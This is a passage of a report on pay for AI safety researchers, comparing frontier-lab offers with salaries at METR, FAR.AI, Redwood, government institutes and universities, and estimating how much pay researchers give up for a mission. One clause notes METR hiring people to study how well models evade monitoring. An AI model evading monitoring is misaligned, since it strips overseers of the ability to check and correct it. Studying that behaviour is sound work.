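New startups also compete for researchers. Nolan reports that Thinking Machines Lab had hired about 20 people from OpenAI before it announced itself in February 2025. Within months, Meta was trying to hire Tulloch away from it. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior researchers to found another AI company, according to 凤凰网科技. Early employees at such a company can get equity at a low starting price, as Omar did at Anthropic, but they take a much larger risk that it will end up worthless.

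Competition has reached other countries too. Companies in Israel were offering sought-after AI researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month in September 2026, plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). Generative AI developers there earned an average of about 46,800 shekels a month in the first half of 2025, but that figure covers a broader group of jobs, so comparing the two does not show how much pay rose. Globes also reports that these researchers often choose an employer for its research problems, colleagues and computing resources. A nonprofit can compete on research problems and colleagues more easily than on pay.

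### Advertised pay for safety jobs

It is unclear how much advertised salaries for safety jobs at labs rose between 2024 and 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that many OpenAI jobs in February 2026 had salaries starting above $200,000, plus equity. OpenAI's robotics advertisements from that September cover different jobs, so comparing the two does not show a trend. The best evidence that the bidding raised pay for safety staff is OpenAI's August 2025 bonus, which a job advertisement would not normally mention.

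A nonprofit can measure the pay trend for the jobs it competes with by comparing job postings over time. California has required employers with at least 15 staff to include a pay range in postings since 2023, and web archives keep many old ones. The postings compared should have the same job title, level and city. For example, if a lab advertised an alignment research job at $300,000 to $450,000 in 2024 and at $340,000 to $500,000 in 2026, the midpoint rose from $375,000 to $420,000, or 12% before inflation. If only the top of the range had risen, the lab might have opened the job to more senior people instead of raising pay for the same work.

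This comparison covers only base salary, and Ruth's total compensation grew even though her base salary did not. So the director should also ask recent candidates about their equity and any retention bonus.

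## What safety nonprofits, government institutes and universities pay

METR now pays base salaries close to those at frontier labs. Most other safety nonprofits pay much lower salaries, and many researchers in government and universities earn less still. Job postings, tax filings, pay bands and surveys make most of these figures public, but each source omits enough to mislead a director who is setting a salary.

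### METR's advertised range

An undated advertisement from METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 a year. It probably dates from the winter of 2023–24, because it describes OpenAI's promise of a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" as recent. In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gave a base range of $250,000 to $450,000. METR (2026) later raised the range for the same posting to between $285,548 and $503,116. A job board's copy, METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), dates the posting to March 10 and still listed the higher range on June 12. The midpoint rose 51% in roughly two and a half years, from $261,500 to about $394,000.

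Part of that rise may reflect a change in the work METR was hiring for. In the March version, METR wanted people to study what models can do and how well they evade monitoring. In the later version, it mainly wanted people to run evaluations, and it put more weight on software engineering than on research science. METR is open to paying "much higher" than the range for exceptional researchers, so $503,116 is not a strict ceiling.

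Business Insider reported the $503,000 figure in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. METR had 35 staff at the time and could not find enough qualified people even at that salary. The article describes METR's pay as close to that of AI companies, but without shares. METR takes no money from frontier labs or their employees, so other donors must fund these salaries.

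The lab postings closest to METR's work list similar base pay. They are Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, all from April or May 2026.

| Job | Base salary range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 |
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | $394,332 |
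| OpenAI, misalignment research | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | $250,000–$445,000 | $347,500 |

METR's midpoint is 7% below Anthropic's and above both of OpenAI's. But some lab jobs can pay much more. Anthropic has advertised a research engineer job paying $350,000 to $850,000 on its red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models.

If METR offered Ruth the midpoint of its salary range, her base salary would be $44,000 higher than at her lab. She would need about $516,000 to match the first-year value of the lab's whole offer, after allowing for tax and risk. The top of METR's range is $13,000 below that.

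METR's 8% retirement match is worth up to $22,844 a year to someone at the bottom of the salary range. METR matches only what employees contribute, and federal rules limit those under 50 to putting $24,500 of their pay into a 401(k), the usual US workplace retirement account, in 2026. For someone earning $503,116, the match is therefore worth about 5% of salary rather than 8%.

### What the tax filings leave out

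A job posting gives the range an employer is willing to pay. A US charity's annual tax return, Form 990, lists what it actually paid its officers, directors and key employees, along with the five highest-paid other employees who received more than $100,000. These returns are free to read on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. They appear late, because a charity whose financial year ends in December can get extensions until the following November, so the newest figures for the nonprofits discussed here are mostly from 2024.

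ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists 11 paid people at METR that year. The highest total was $268,462, for a technical employee who received $184,335 from METR and $84,127, listed in a separate column, from a related organization. That organization was probably the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR had recently separated.

With both columns counted, METR's six listed technical staff received between $144,693 and $268,462, and the median was about $227,000. At about the start of that year, METR had advertised pay of up to $365,000, over $96,000 more than any of the six received. The top of an advertised range is a poor guide to typical pay, and this is probably true of the $503,116 figure too.

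Reported pay can also be misleading when someone joins or leaves partway through a year. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists $178,673 for a technical employee who left Redwood in June 2023. If that was six months of ordinary salary, the yearly rate was about $357,000, which is plausible because the same person received $384,872 in 2022.

The form can also omit most of the staff. FAR.AI, a California nonprofit that does technical safety research, had 22 employees in 2024. A copy of its filing on the data site Siviq shows that only six received more than $100,000, with a median of about $154,000. The other 16 averaged about $62,000, probably in part because some worked for only a few months.

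### Ryan Kidd's collection of filings

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, collected these filings from ProPublica's pages for 2019 to 2023 while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. The collection covers many AI safety nonprofits and groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Kidd left out OpenAI, whose best-paid staff work for its for-profit arm, but included the nonprofit arm of Open Philanthropy, though that funder's best-paid people probably worked for a separate company.

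The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000. This is the mode, or the peak of the distribution, and typical pay was probably somewhat higher. Kidd found that the data roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of pay forms a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

If σ were 0.4, for example, a mode of $178,000 would imply a median of about $209,000 and a mean of about $226,000.

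The collection leaves out many people who earned under $100,000, so its medians may be too high. At FAR.AI in 2024, the forms omitted 16 of 22 people. Kidd thinks the omissions barely affect the medians, because the data fit a curve with few people below $100,000 (about 3%, with a σ of 0.4). But the curve describes only the people listed on the forms, so it cannot show how many were left out. Part-year pay makes the figures too low, unless Kidd corrected for it. The $178,000 is therefore best read as typical pay among the better-paid staff of these organizations, including many who do no research.

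Kidd also found that organizations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. Kidd suspected that funding was the main reason and that inconsistent pay policies might also contribute. Funding looks less important in the 2024 filings. Redwood paid its chief executive $272,164, 19% more than FAR.AI paid its own. Yet Redwood took in only $22,060 that year and drew on its reserves, while FAR.AI took in $24.3 million.

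Different pay policies could explain this better. According to its filing, FAR.AI sets salaries by looking at organizations of similar size, field, location and "non-profit nature," while METR compares its base salaries with those of the top labs. Two nonprofits can therefore hire from the same pool of researchers and pay very different salaries.

### Pay at other safety nonprofits

Other filings show a similar spread. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* covers a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and promotes safety standards. Lucidodata also has figures for EleutherAI, which studies interpretability and alignment. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the chief executive's pay, probably for 2023, at one of the oldest groups in the field. The other figures in the table are for 2024.

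| Nonprofit | Research staff | Top executive |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Chief scientist, $314,922 | $272,164 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research engineer, $192,000 | $321,000 |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist, $135,623; research engineer, $135,342 | $229,331 |
| EleutherAI | Lead researcher, $165,000; senior researcher, $111,000; researcher, $104,000 | Not listed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not listed | $149,883 |

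FAR.AI's pay has probably risen since then. In October 2025, FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* (2025) offered $100,000 to $175,000 for a job that could be done remotely. By May 2026, FAR.AI was offering $170,000 to $270,000 for a research lead who would set an agenda and build a team. Even the top of that range is below METR's minimum for technical staff. Location may explain some of the difference, since METR wants its technical staff in Berkeley three to five days a week.

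### Government pay bands and university surveys

Government employers usually list pay ranges in their job advertisements. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute offered researchers about £65,000 to £145,000 a year ($88,000 to $196,000), depending on their level. Much of this was a technical allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The allowance made up roughly half the pay of the most senior researchers, who still earned less than a fifth of the £794,000 that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent on wages per employee that year.

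Pay bands leave out pensions. In the British civil service, the employer contributes nearly 29% of pensionable salary, although allowances may not be pensionable. In the United States, the maximum salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, but agencies can pay some specialists more.

Epoch AI estimates from National Science Foundation data that a postdoc earns $50,000 a year, which is probably too low for someone starting in AI today. In 2024, the National Institutes of Health set a minimum of $61,008 for first-year postdocs on its fellowships, and postdocs in computer science often earn more than those in biology.

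Epoch AI bases its estimate for professors on the Taulbee survey, which covers computer science departments in North America. Salaries in such surveys usually cover only the nine-month academic year. Very roughly, US computer science departments pay assistant professors $125,000 and full professors $200,000 for those nine months. A professor with a research grant can often add two months of summer pay at the same monthly rate, which would raise an assistant professor's pay to about $153,000. The surveys also exclude consulting fees, startup shares and part-time jobs at labs, so a well-known AI professor may earn far more.

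### Whether universities should try to compete

In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that universities should not try to match company pay. They worry that high pay draws people away from the institutions that do curiosity-driven research and can criticize companies independently. They cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

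They also think that enormous pay packages for individuals reflect a mistaken view of how science works. Larger teams produced papers with more impact throughout the 20th century, and hundreds of people worked to detect gravitational waves. Sanders and Schneier therefore want universities to raise graduate stipends and postdoc salaries, and to limit the growth of pay for prominent professors. They also want universities to attract people by offering intellectual freedom and credit for public work, such as maintaining open-source software.

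The evidence on departures does not show how much pay mattered. The 100-fold difference is between groups that differ in both age and citations, and labs also offer far more computing power, which is another reason to move.

Epoch AI's account of superstar pay contradicts Sanders and Schneier's argument about teams, though it wasn't written as a reply to them. A team of hundreds may still depend on the person who chooses its experiments, so the better research done by large teams doesn't show that their leaders are overpaid.

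But Epoch AI also accepts that a race between labs could push pay far beyond what benefits society. It compares the labs to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster. In such a race, a $50 million package could make sense for the lab that pays it and still be a waste for society.

The proposal to raise junior pay is cheap by this market's standards. Raising ten postdocs' pay by $20,000 each would cost $200,000 a year before payroll taxes, about half the midpoint of METR's salary range. Limiting professors' pay is riskier, because a department that loses its best-known AI safety professor may also lose the postdocs who came to work with that person.

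### The gap by seniority

The next table compares these jobs with three lab offers. The mid-level offer is Ruth's, valued at the starting share price. The junior offer's base salary is the bottom of OpenAI's alignment oversight range, and the senior offer's is the top of Anthropic's alignment science range. Total compensation for these two offers is assumed to be 1.53 times base salary, as it is for Ruth. The table excludes benefits.

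| Level and job | Base salary | Total compensation | Base as share of lab's | Total as share of lab's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Junior:** frontier lab | $250,000 | $382,000 | 100% | 100% |
| METR, bottom of range (2026) | $286,000 | $286,000 | 114% | 75% |
| EleutherAI researcher (2024) | $104,000 | $104,000 | 42% | 27% |
| UK AI Security Institute, lowest level (2025) | $88,000 | $88,000 | 35% | 23% |
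| First-year postdoc (2024) | $61,000 | $61,000 | 24% | 16% |
| **Mid-level:** frontier lab | $350,000 | $535,000 | 100% | 100% |
| METR, midpoint (2026) | $394,000 | $394,000 | 113% | 74% |
| Center for AI Safety research engineer (2024) | $192,000 | $192,000 | 55% | 36% |
| FAR.AI research scientist (2024) | $136,000 | $136,000 | 39% | 25% |
| Assistant professor (approximate) | $125,000 | $153,000 | 36% | 29% |
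| **Senior:** frontier lab | $500,000 | $764,000 | 100% | 100% |
| METR, top of range (2026) | $503,000 | $503,000 | 101% | 66% |
| Redwood chief scientist (2024) | $315,000 | $315,000 | 63% | 41% |
| Full professor (approximate) | $200,000 | $244,000 | 40% | 32% |
| UK AI Security Institute, highest level (2025) | $196,000 | $196,000 | 39% | 26% |

METR matches or beats the lab's base salary at every level, but pays only 66% to 75% of the lab's total because of the lab's bonus and equity. For the other employers, low base salaries account for much of the gap. The Center for AI Safety paid its research engineer $158,000 less than Ruth's base salary alone.

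These ratios depend heavily on how much equity the lab offers. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier labs receive around $1 million a year in total pay, and METR's midpoint is 39% of that. METR's highest advertised salary is less than a fifth of the stock that Omar, who joined Anthropic in 2023, receives each year. The ratios based on 2024 pay are a little too low because the table compares that pay with lab offers from 2026.

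### Has the gap widened since 2023?

The pay gap has widened enormously for people who, like Omar, already worked at a successful lab in 2023, because their shares have risen in value.

METR may have narrowed the gap with Anthropic in base salary. METR's midpoint rose by 51%, and the midpoint for Anthropic's alignment jobs rose by a larger percentage only if it was below about $282,000 at the end of 2023. A director could check this against archived postings.

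Redwood's chief scientist and chief executive, by contrast, each received almost exactly the same pay in 2024 as in 2023, while US prices rose by about 3%. Any raise at the labs that year would have left Redwood further behind, although two salaries over one year are limited evidence.

The pay gap is hardest to judge for a researcher choosing today between a nonprofit and a new job at a lab. OpenAI's 2025 bonuses suggest that labs became more generous, but labs do not publish the size of the equity grants they give new safety researchers, so outsiders cannot tell whether those grants have grown faster than METR's salaries.

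## Estimating how much pay researchers will give up for a mission

Ruth's lab offers her more than METR would, and far more than FAR.AI would. Whether she would take either nonprofit's job depends on her mission discount. Economists have estimated similar discounts for biologists, charity staff and online freelancers. No one seems to have published an estimate for AI safety researchers, so a director has to reason from these groups.

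### The choice as a formula

Let w_N be the nonprofit's salary, and let w_L be the guaranteed salary that Ruth would value as much as the lab's whole pay package. Let b_N and b_L be what everything else about each job is worth to her in dollars a year, including the cause, the colleagues, the computing, the hours and the freedom to publish. She takes the nonprofit job if

w_N + b_N ≥ w_L + b_L

which is the same as

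w_L − w_N ≤ b_N − b_L

The right-hand side is the largest pay cut she would accept, which is her mission discount in dollars, D. Dividing D by w_L gives d, the discount as a share of the lab's offer. "Mission" is a slightly loose name, since D also includes things like shorter hours.

For Ruth, w_L is about $516,000, the salary a nonprofit would need to pay to match the first-year value of the lab's offer. She would give up $122,000, or 24%, at METR's midpoint of $394,000. She would give up 63% at the $192,000 that the Center for AI Safety paid a research engineer in 2024, and 74% at FAR.AI's $136,000 for a research scientist. If D, the most she would give up, is $150,000, she accepts METR's offer and refuses the other two.

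It matters a lot whether D or d stays fixed as lab pay rises. The table compares a constant 25% discount with a constant $100,000 discount.

| Lab's offer | Pay cut at 25% | Lowest salary accepted at 25% | Lowest salary accepted with a $100,000 discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| $1,280,000 | $320,000 | $960,000 | $1,180,000 |

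Economists often assume that each 1% of extra pay adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however much she already earns. A researcher's well-being from a salary w is then ln(w), and she takes the nonprofit job if ln(w_N) + m ≥ ln(w_L), where w_N is the nonprofit's salary, w_L is the lab's, and m is the extra well-being she gets from the nonprofit's work. The lowest salary she accepts is w_L × e^(−m), which is the same percentage of the lab's offer however high that offer is. If m is 0.288, that percentage is 75%.

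If lab salaries triple, a researcher who is as devoted to the cause as before may still give up the same share of her pay for it. She would then sacrifice three times as many dollars, but a nonprofit would also have to pay her three times as much. The exception is a researcher who has no use for more than, say, $300,000 a year, who would accept that salary from a nonprofit whatever the lab offered.

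### Scientists who accept less to publish

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied whether biologists accept lower pay for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research. He surveyed postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several job offers, and compared the offers that each person received. Employers that let their scientists publish offered roughly 25% less. This discount appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person. Comparing average pay across employers hides it, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

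The sample was small, and employers may offer more than the minimum a scientist would accept. But this design comes closest to Ruth's situation, and the benefit is also relevant because safety nonprofits generally publish their research, while labs keep much of theirs secret.

Individuals can differ widely around an average of 25%. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

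Candidates who thought themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, would give up more pay to be able to publish, but they still cost more to hire than other candidates for jobs that allowed publishing. Suppose a star researcher would want $600,000 at a lab that bars publishing and would take 25% less at one that allows it, while an average researcher would want $400,000 and take 5% less. The star would give up $150,000 to publish but still cost $450,000, compared with $380,000 for the average researcher.

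*The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, also raises the problem that some scientists accept lower pay because publications will help them earn more later. They may then ask for a raise or leave. A nonprofit should not expect a safety researcher to keep accepting the same discount if she is spending two years there to build a public record before joining a lab.

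### Pay gaps between nonprofits and companies

Economists have also compared the pay of people already in nonprofit and for-profit jobs. Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, used two national data sets on US white-collar workers. Managers and professionals at nonprofits earned about 20% less than those at companies, and clerical and sales workers about 5% less. Preston theorized that people accept lower wages for the chance to provide something that benefits society, but acknowledged that the gap might instead exist because nonprofits attract less able workers.

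*Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?* (Leete, 2001) used 1990 census data on 4.1 million private-sector employees and found either no pay gap between nonprofit and for-profit workers across the economy or a slight advantage for nonprofit workers. It did find significant gaps within particular occupations and industries. The economy-wide average is weak evidence of how much pay people will give up for a mission, because it includes jobs that are much the same in both sectors, such as hospital nursing.

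*Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) controlled for differences in ability by following people who changed jobs, using Florida tax and earnings records from 2003 to 2012 that covered about 178,000 moves between nonprofits and companies. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5% less on average, but four-fifths of that gap came from differences between the workers. The same person earned only about 1% less at a nonprofit than at a company.

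The nonprofit pay penalty was larger for high earners. It was 10% at the 95th percentile of earnings, while workers in the bottom quarter earned more at nonprofits. The penalty was 13% in legal aid, where the charitable purpose is obvious, but childcare workers earned 5% more at nonprofits. Using data on California workplaces, DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) also found that nonprofits paid less and that the gap grew with skill.

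Preference for a mission is only one possible reason for the pay penalty among high earners. Johnston and Johnston point out that the IRS can penalize charities' managers and board members for "unreasonable" pay, which may make boards cautious. Some people may also have taken a pay cut for an easier job, which is hard to check because the Florida records don't include working hours.

*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) similarly finds that the 28% pay gap between academic and industrial scientists falls to 13% after adjusting for personal characteristics and for who chooses each kind of job. A director who treated the raw gap as the pay scientists give up would overestimate it by a factor of more than two.

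### Experiments on pay and purpose

Experiments can vary what workers know about an employer while keeping the job the same. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people on two online job sites and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks, 434 US workers stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. The experiment then drew a payment at random, and only workers who had agreed to that amount could do the job, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Workers who read about the giving asked for an average of 14.0 cents, against 15.8 cents for the others, a difference of about 11% that was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings responded much more strongly. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message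 eliminated most of that premium.

In the second experiment, on the freelance site Elance, workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job. But neither employer was a charity, and survey answers from the first experiment suggest that workers took the message as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. Workers may interpret a nonprofit's mission the same way, though the resulting advantage would disappear once they saw how the nonprofit actually treats them.

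For *Polarizing Corporations* (2024), Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues worked with Brazil's largest job platform to have job-seekers rate invented postings. The job-seekers knew that the platform would use their ratings to recommend real jobs. They valued a signal of good environmental, social or governance practices at about 10% of average wages. In the paper's model of the whole labor market, skilled workers would accept about 14% less pay (0.150 log points) in exchange for such practices, and unskilled workers about 1% less.

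### How far the estimates carry over

The next table applies five of these estimates to Ruth, whose lab offer is worth $516,000 to her.

| Group | Discount | Ruth's lowest acceptable salary |
|---|---|---|
| Florida job changers at the 95th percentile of earnings | 10% | $464,000 |
| Academic scientists, after adjustment | 13% | $449,000 |
| Skilled job-seekers in Brazil | 14% | $444,000 |
| US managers and professionals in Preston's data | 20% | $413,000 |
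| Biologists free to publish | 25% | $387,000 |

Only the biologists' discount is large enough for Ruth to accept METR's midpoint salary. None of the discounts is close to the 63% or 74% pay cut she would have to take to work for the 2024 salaries at the Center for AI Safety or FAR.AI. Researchers who work for such salaries either care much more about the mission than the people in these studies or did not have an offer like hers, and tax filings cannot show which is true.

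The finding most likely to apply to AI researchers is that more skilled people give up a larger share of their pay for a mission. It appears in the US wage data, in Brazil and, more tentatively, among Burbano's best-rated workers. The wide variation in how much pay people give up probably applies to AI researchers too.

The size of the discount is much less certain. Some of the employers in these studies merely gave to charity or had good environmental practices, and someone who believes that AI could kill billions of people may care far more about working to prevent it. But nobody in the studies is known to have turned down several hundred thousand dollars a year, or shares that might multiply in value. A person who would give up $12,000 of a $60,000 salary might not give up $256,000 of $1.28 million, although both are 20%.

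Computer scientists in general seem to put ethics well below pay. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical and social issues. Many who had ethical concerns about a company justified applying anyway, often by saying they wanted the money. The sample was small. People who answer unpaid surveys also tend to be more socially engaged than average, so ethics may be an even lower priority than these results suggest.

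However, a nonprofit does not need to persuade the average graduate. In a hypothetical group of 100 qualified researchers who all have Ruth's offer, five would give up 75% of it, 15 would give up 40%, 30 would give up 20%, and 50 would give up nothing. A nonprofit paying $136,000 could hire from the first five. At $394,000 it could hire from 20 people, and at $413,000 from 50. A nonprofit can therefore run for years on low salaries with a small group of believers, but then have to pay much more to grow.

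### When the lab has a mission too

D is b_N minus b_L, so it shrinks if the lab's work also appeals to the candidate. Suppose Ruth would give up $150,000 a year in pay to do safety research at a nonprofit instead of ordinary engineering. If the lab offers her a safety job that she values at $120,000 a year more than ordinary engineering, her discount is only $30,000.

Companies have good reason to make such offers. The Brazilian job-seekers were responding to for-profit firms, and *Polarization Purpose and Profit* (2026) cites research in which workers earned 9% less at firms in more sustainable sectors. It also presents a model in which companies compete for staff by offering a sense of purpose, which some investors also value. After the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for a very similar job at Anthropic, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro,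 2024) suggested that a lab's commitment to safety was becoming a recruiting advantage.

Labs also have more computing power. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) asked US professors how much salary they would trade for research resources, and the median professor would give up 10 cents for each extra dollar of research funding. At that rate, an extra $1 million a year in computing at the lab would be worth $100,000 in salary to Ruth. This is only a rough guide, because the professors' choices were hypothetical and few of them need computing on that scale. But adding that $100,000 to the lab's $120,000 safety job would make Ruth's discount negative, so the nonprofit would have to pay her more than the lab does.

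If people will accept less pay to work on safety, Anthropic should be able to pay less than OpenAI, since it has long presented itself as the more safety-focused company. People on AI safety forums have debated this and pointed to two effects that would instead raise pay at Anthropic. There are fewer safety-minded candidates, so Anthropic may have to pay more to get them. They may also be more motivated, which would make them worth more to the company.

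Extra motivation may matter little among people who already work extremely hard, but it could matter more in tasks that managers cannot easily measure. For example, an engineer who cares about the result might be more willing to report a flaw in her own project than one who cares mainly about her performance review.

Anthropic's advertised salaries show no sign that researchers accept less pay to work there. The midpoint of its range for alignment researchers was $425,000, which was 15% above the midpoint for OpenAI's misalignment researchers and 22% above the midpoint for OpenAI's alignment oversight job. These figures exclude equity, and the jobs may differ in seniority.

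Anthropic's staff might be willing to give up pay for a mission even if Anthropic pays as much as its competitors or more. It pays fixed rates by level, and each rate has to attract the least mission-driven person the company needs at that level. A researcher who would work for half as much gets the same rate as everyone else at her level, and a nonprofit might still be able to hire her for less.

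### Taking the lab job and donating the difference

A researcher who cares about safety could also take a job at a lab and use the salary to pay other people to do safety research, which effective altruists call earning to give. In *Altruism and Occupational Choice*, Morduch and Szafarz (2019) distinguish two motives. A pure altruist cares about what the charity achieves, so she should be willing to fund the work if that achieves more than doing it herself. Someone who gives for the "warm glow" gets satisfaction from her own part in the work, and may prefer to do the research herself.

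Suppose a researcher can earn $1.28 million a year at a lab or $400,000 at a nonprofit, which spends $600,000 a year in total to employ each researcher. If she takes the lab job, lives on $400,000 before tax and donates the other $880,000, her donation pays for about 1.5 researcher-years. The nonprofit also keeps the $600,000 it would have spent on employing her, so it can pay for about 2.5 researcher-years by other people in total. Joining the nonprofit is better only if a year of her own research is worth more than those 2.5 researcher-years.

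Tax reduces the donation somewhat. US taxpayers can generally deduct cash gifts to charity only up to 60% of their income in a year, which here is $768,000, but they can carry any excess forward to later years. With no deduction and a 45% tax rate, she would have $484,000 to give, and the nonprofit could pay for 1.8 researcher-years in total. A lab that matched her donations would raise that number.

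The $1.28 million is Anthropic's average cost per employee across the whole company, and part of it pays for benefits that employees can't donate. The next table shows how much the argument depends on the pay of the person making the choice. It ignores tax and assumes that Omar, who joined Anthropic in 2023, gets the same $385,000 in cash as Ruth.

| Lab pay per year | Donation | Researcher-years from the donation | Total, with the $600,000 the nonprofit keeps |
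|---|---|---|---|
| $535,000 (Ruth, at the starting share price) | $135,000 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| $1 million (Epoch AI's estimate for most lab researchers) | $600,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| $1.28 million (Anthropic's average cost) | $880,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| $3.2 million (Omar, at the listing price) | $2.8 million | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Ruth should join the nonprofit if she is at least 25% better than the person it would hire instead, while Omar should join only if he is worth almost six ordinary researchers.

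One reply is that extra money does not easily get a nonprofit the scarce researchers it needs. METR could not fill its jobs in 2026 even with salaries of up to $503,000, so another donation might have gone unspent. In the $1.28 million case, joining is the better choice if less than about 40% of the money turns into research as good as hers. This reply is strongest for senior researchers who can lead a team. It is weaker where a nonprofit has good applicants it cannot afford, or could use the money for computing. METR also takes no money from frontier labs' employees, so a lab researcher who thinks METR does the best work cannot fund it.

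Another objection is that her work at the lab may speed up the development of dangerous AI. If she thinks it does harm that would take 1.5 researcher-years of safety work to undo, the gain from donating disappears. Defenders of earning to give would say that her own effect is small because the lab would otherwise hire someone almost as good. That is plausible for an ordinary engineer but hard to believe of someone paid $10 million a year, because a lab pays that much only if it expects her to make a large difference. The people who could donate the most may therefore also do the most harm, unless they work on safety at the lab. In that case, their research counts in favor of the lab job.

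Intentions to give may also fade. A researcher who gets used to a lab salary may buy a house she couldn't afford without that salary, and her new colleagues may change her mind about the risks. If she has a 15% chance each year of ending her donations for good, she will on average donate only 54% of what she planned over ten years. She can protect against this by moving shares as soon as possible into a donor-advised fund, which lets her recommend grants but not take the money back. A fair comparison would also allow for the chance that she leaves the nonprofit, perhaps for a lab.

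### Measuring the discount from real offers

The best evidence would come from people who had to choose between a safety nonprofit and a lab. A candidate who turns down a lab offer worth $516,000 to work at a nonprofit for $394,000 is willing to give up at least 24% of her pay, while one who takes the lab offer is willing to give up less than that. A candidate with no lab offer reveals nothing about how much she would give up, however low a salary she accepts.

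Individual cases can be misleading. For example, if the best offer Ilya Sutskever turned down to join OpenAI was three times his $1.9 million pay there, he gave up 67% of what he could have earned. But he was helping to found the organization and direct its research, which few nonprofit jobs allow.

With a few hundred offers, a researcher could estimate how the chance of acceptance changes with pay, using a standard formula:

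P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × ln(w_N / w_L))))

Here a measures how attractive the nonprofit is when the two jobs pay the same, and b measures how strongly candidates respond to pay. Half of candidates accept when w_N / w_L equals e^(−a/b). If a were 2 and b were 5, the median candidate would accept a pay cut of up to 33%. With those values, about 66% of people with Ruth's offer would accept METR's midpoint salary, and about 1% would accept FAR.AI's 2024 pay.

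No single safety nonprofit makes enough offers to estimate how much pay researchers will give up, so several would have to give their offer records to a neutral third party. Each record should include the salary, the job level, the candidate's best competing offer with its equity terms, and whether the candidate accepted. Candidates may exaggerate competing offers to get a higher salary, so the nonprofits should ask about those offers after the candidate has decided, and ask to see the offer letter. The data would still leave out everyone who saw the advertised salary and never applied.

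Surveys could reach some of those people. MATS, for instance, could ask its trainees for the lowest salary they would accept in jobs that differ only in the employer, much as Sauermann and Roach did with publishing. Answers about imaginary jobs may not match real choices, so the surveyors should contact the same people a year or two later and compare their answers with the jobs they took.

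## Who moves between labs and nonprofits, and why

Some safety researchers who changed employers have publicly explained why. Few mention pay, and those few describe it as something they sacrificed or as a possible source of bias.

### Moves to the labs

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he eventually led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design its model spec, the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he thought he was especially well placed to do this work. He had also written about frontier AI from a distance for years and wanted to see what it would take to put his ideas into practice.

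No nonprofit could have offered Carlsmith his job working on Claude's spec, because Anthropic decides what goes into it. He joined the company even though he thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He was unsure whether he could do more good elsewhere.

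Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and former chief executive, went to a think tank before joining Anthropic in 2025. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, his 2024 post about the first move, mentions the think tank's knowledge of international affairs and its contacts outside AI circles. Since joining Anthropic, he has argued that a frontier lab can develop cheap safety measures for other companies to copy, and that if Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his choice is weak evidence of what would attract other people.

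Several of Carlsmith's colleagues went to nonprofits instead. Tom Davidson joined the research group Forethought in early 2025, Lukas Finnveden joined Redwood Research that summer, and Ajeya Cotra was at METR by 2026. They and Carlsmith had all worked for years on the same questions about AI risk, so believing that AI is dangerous evidently doesn't determine which kind of employer someone chooses.

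### Moves away from the labs

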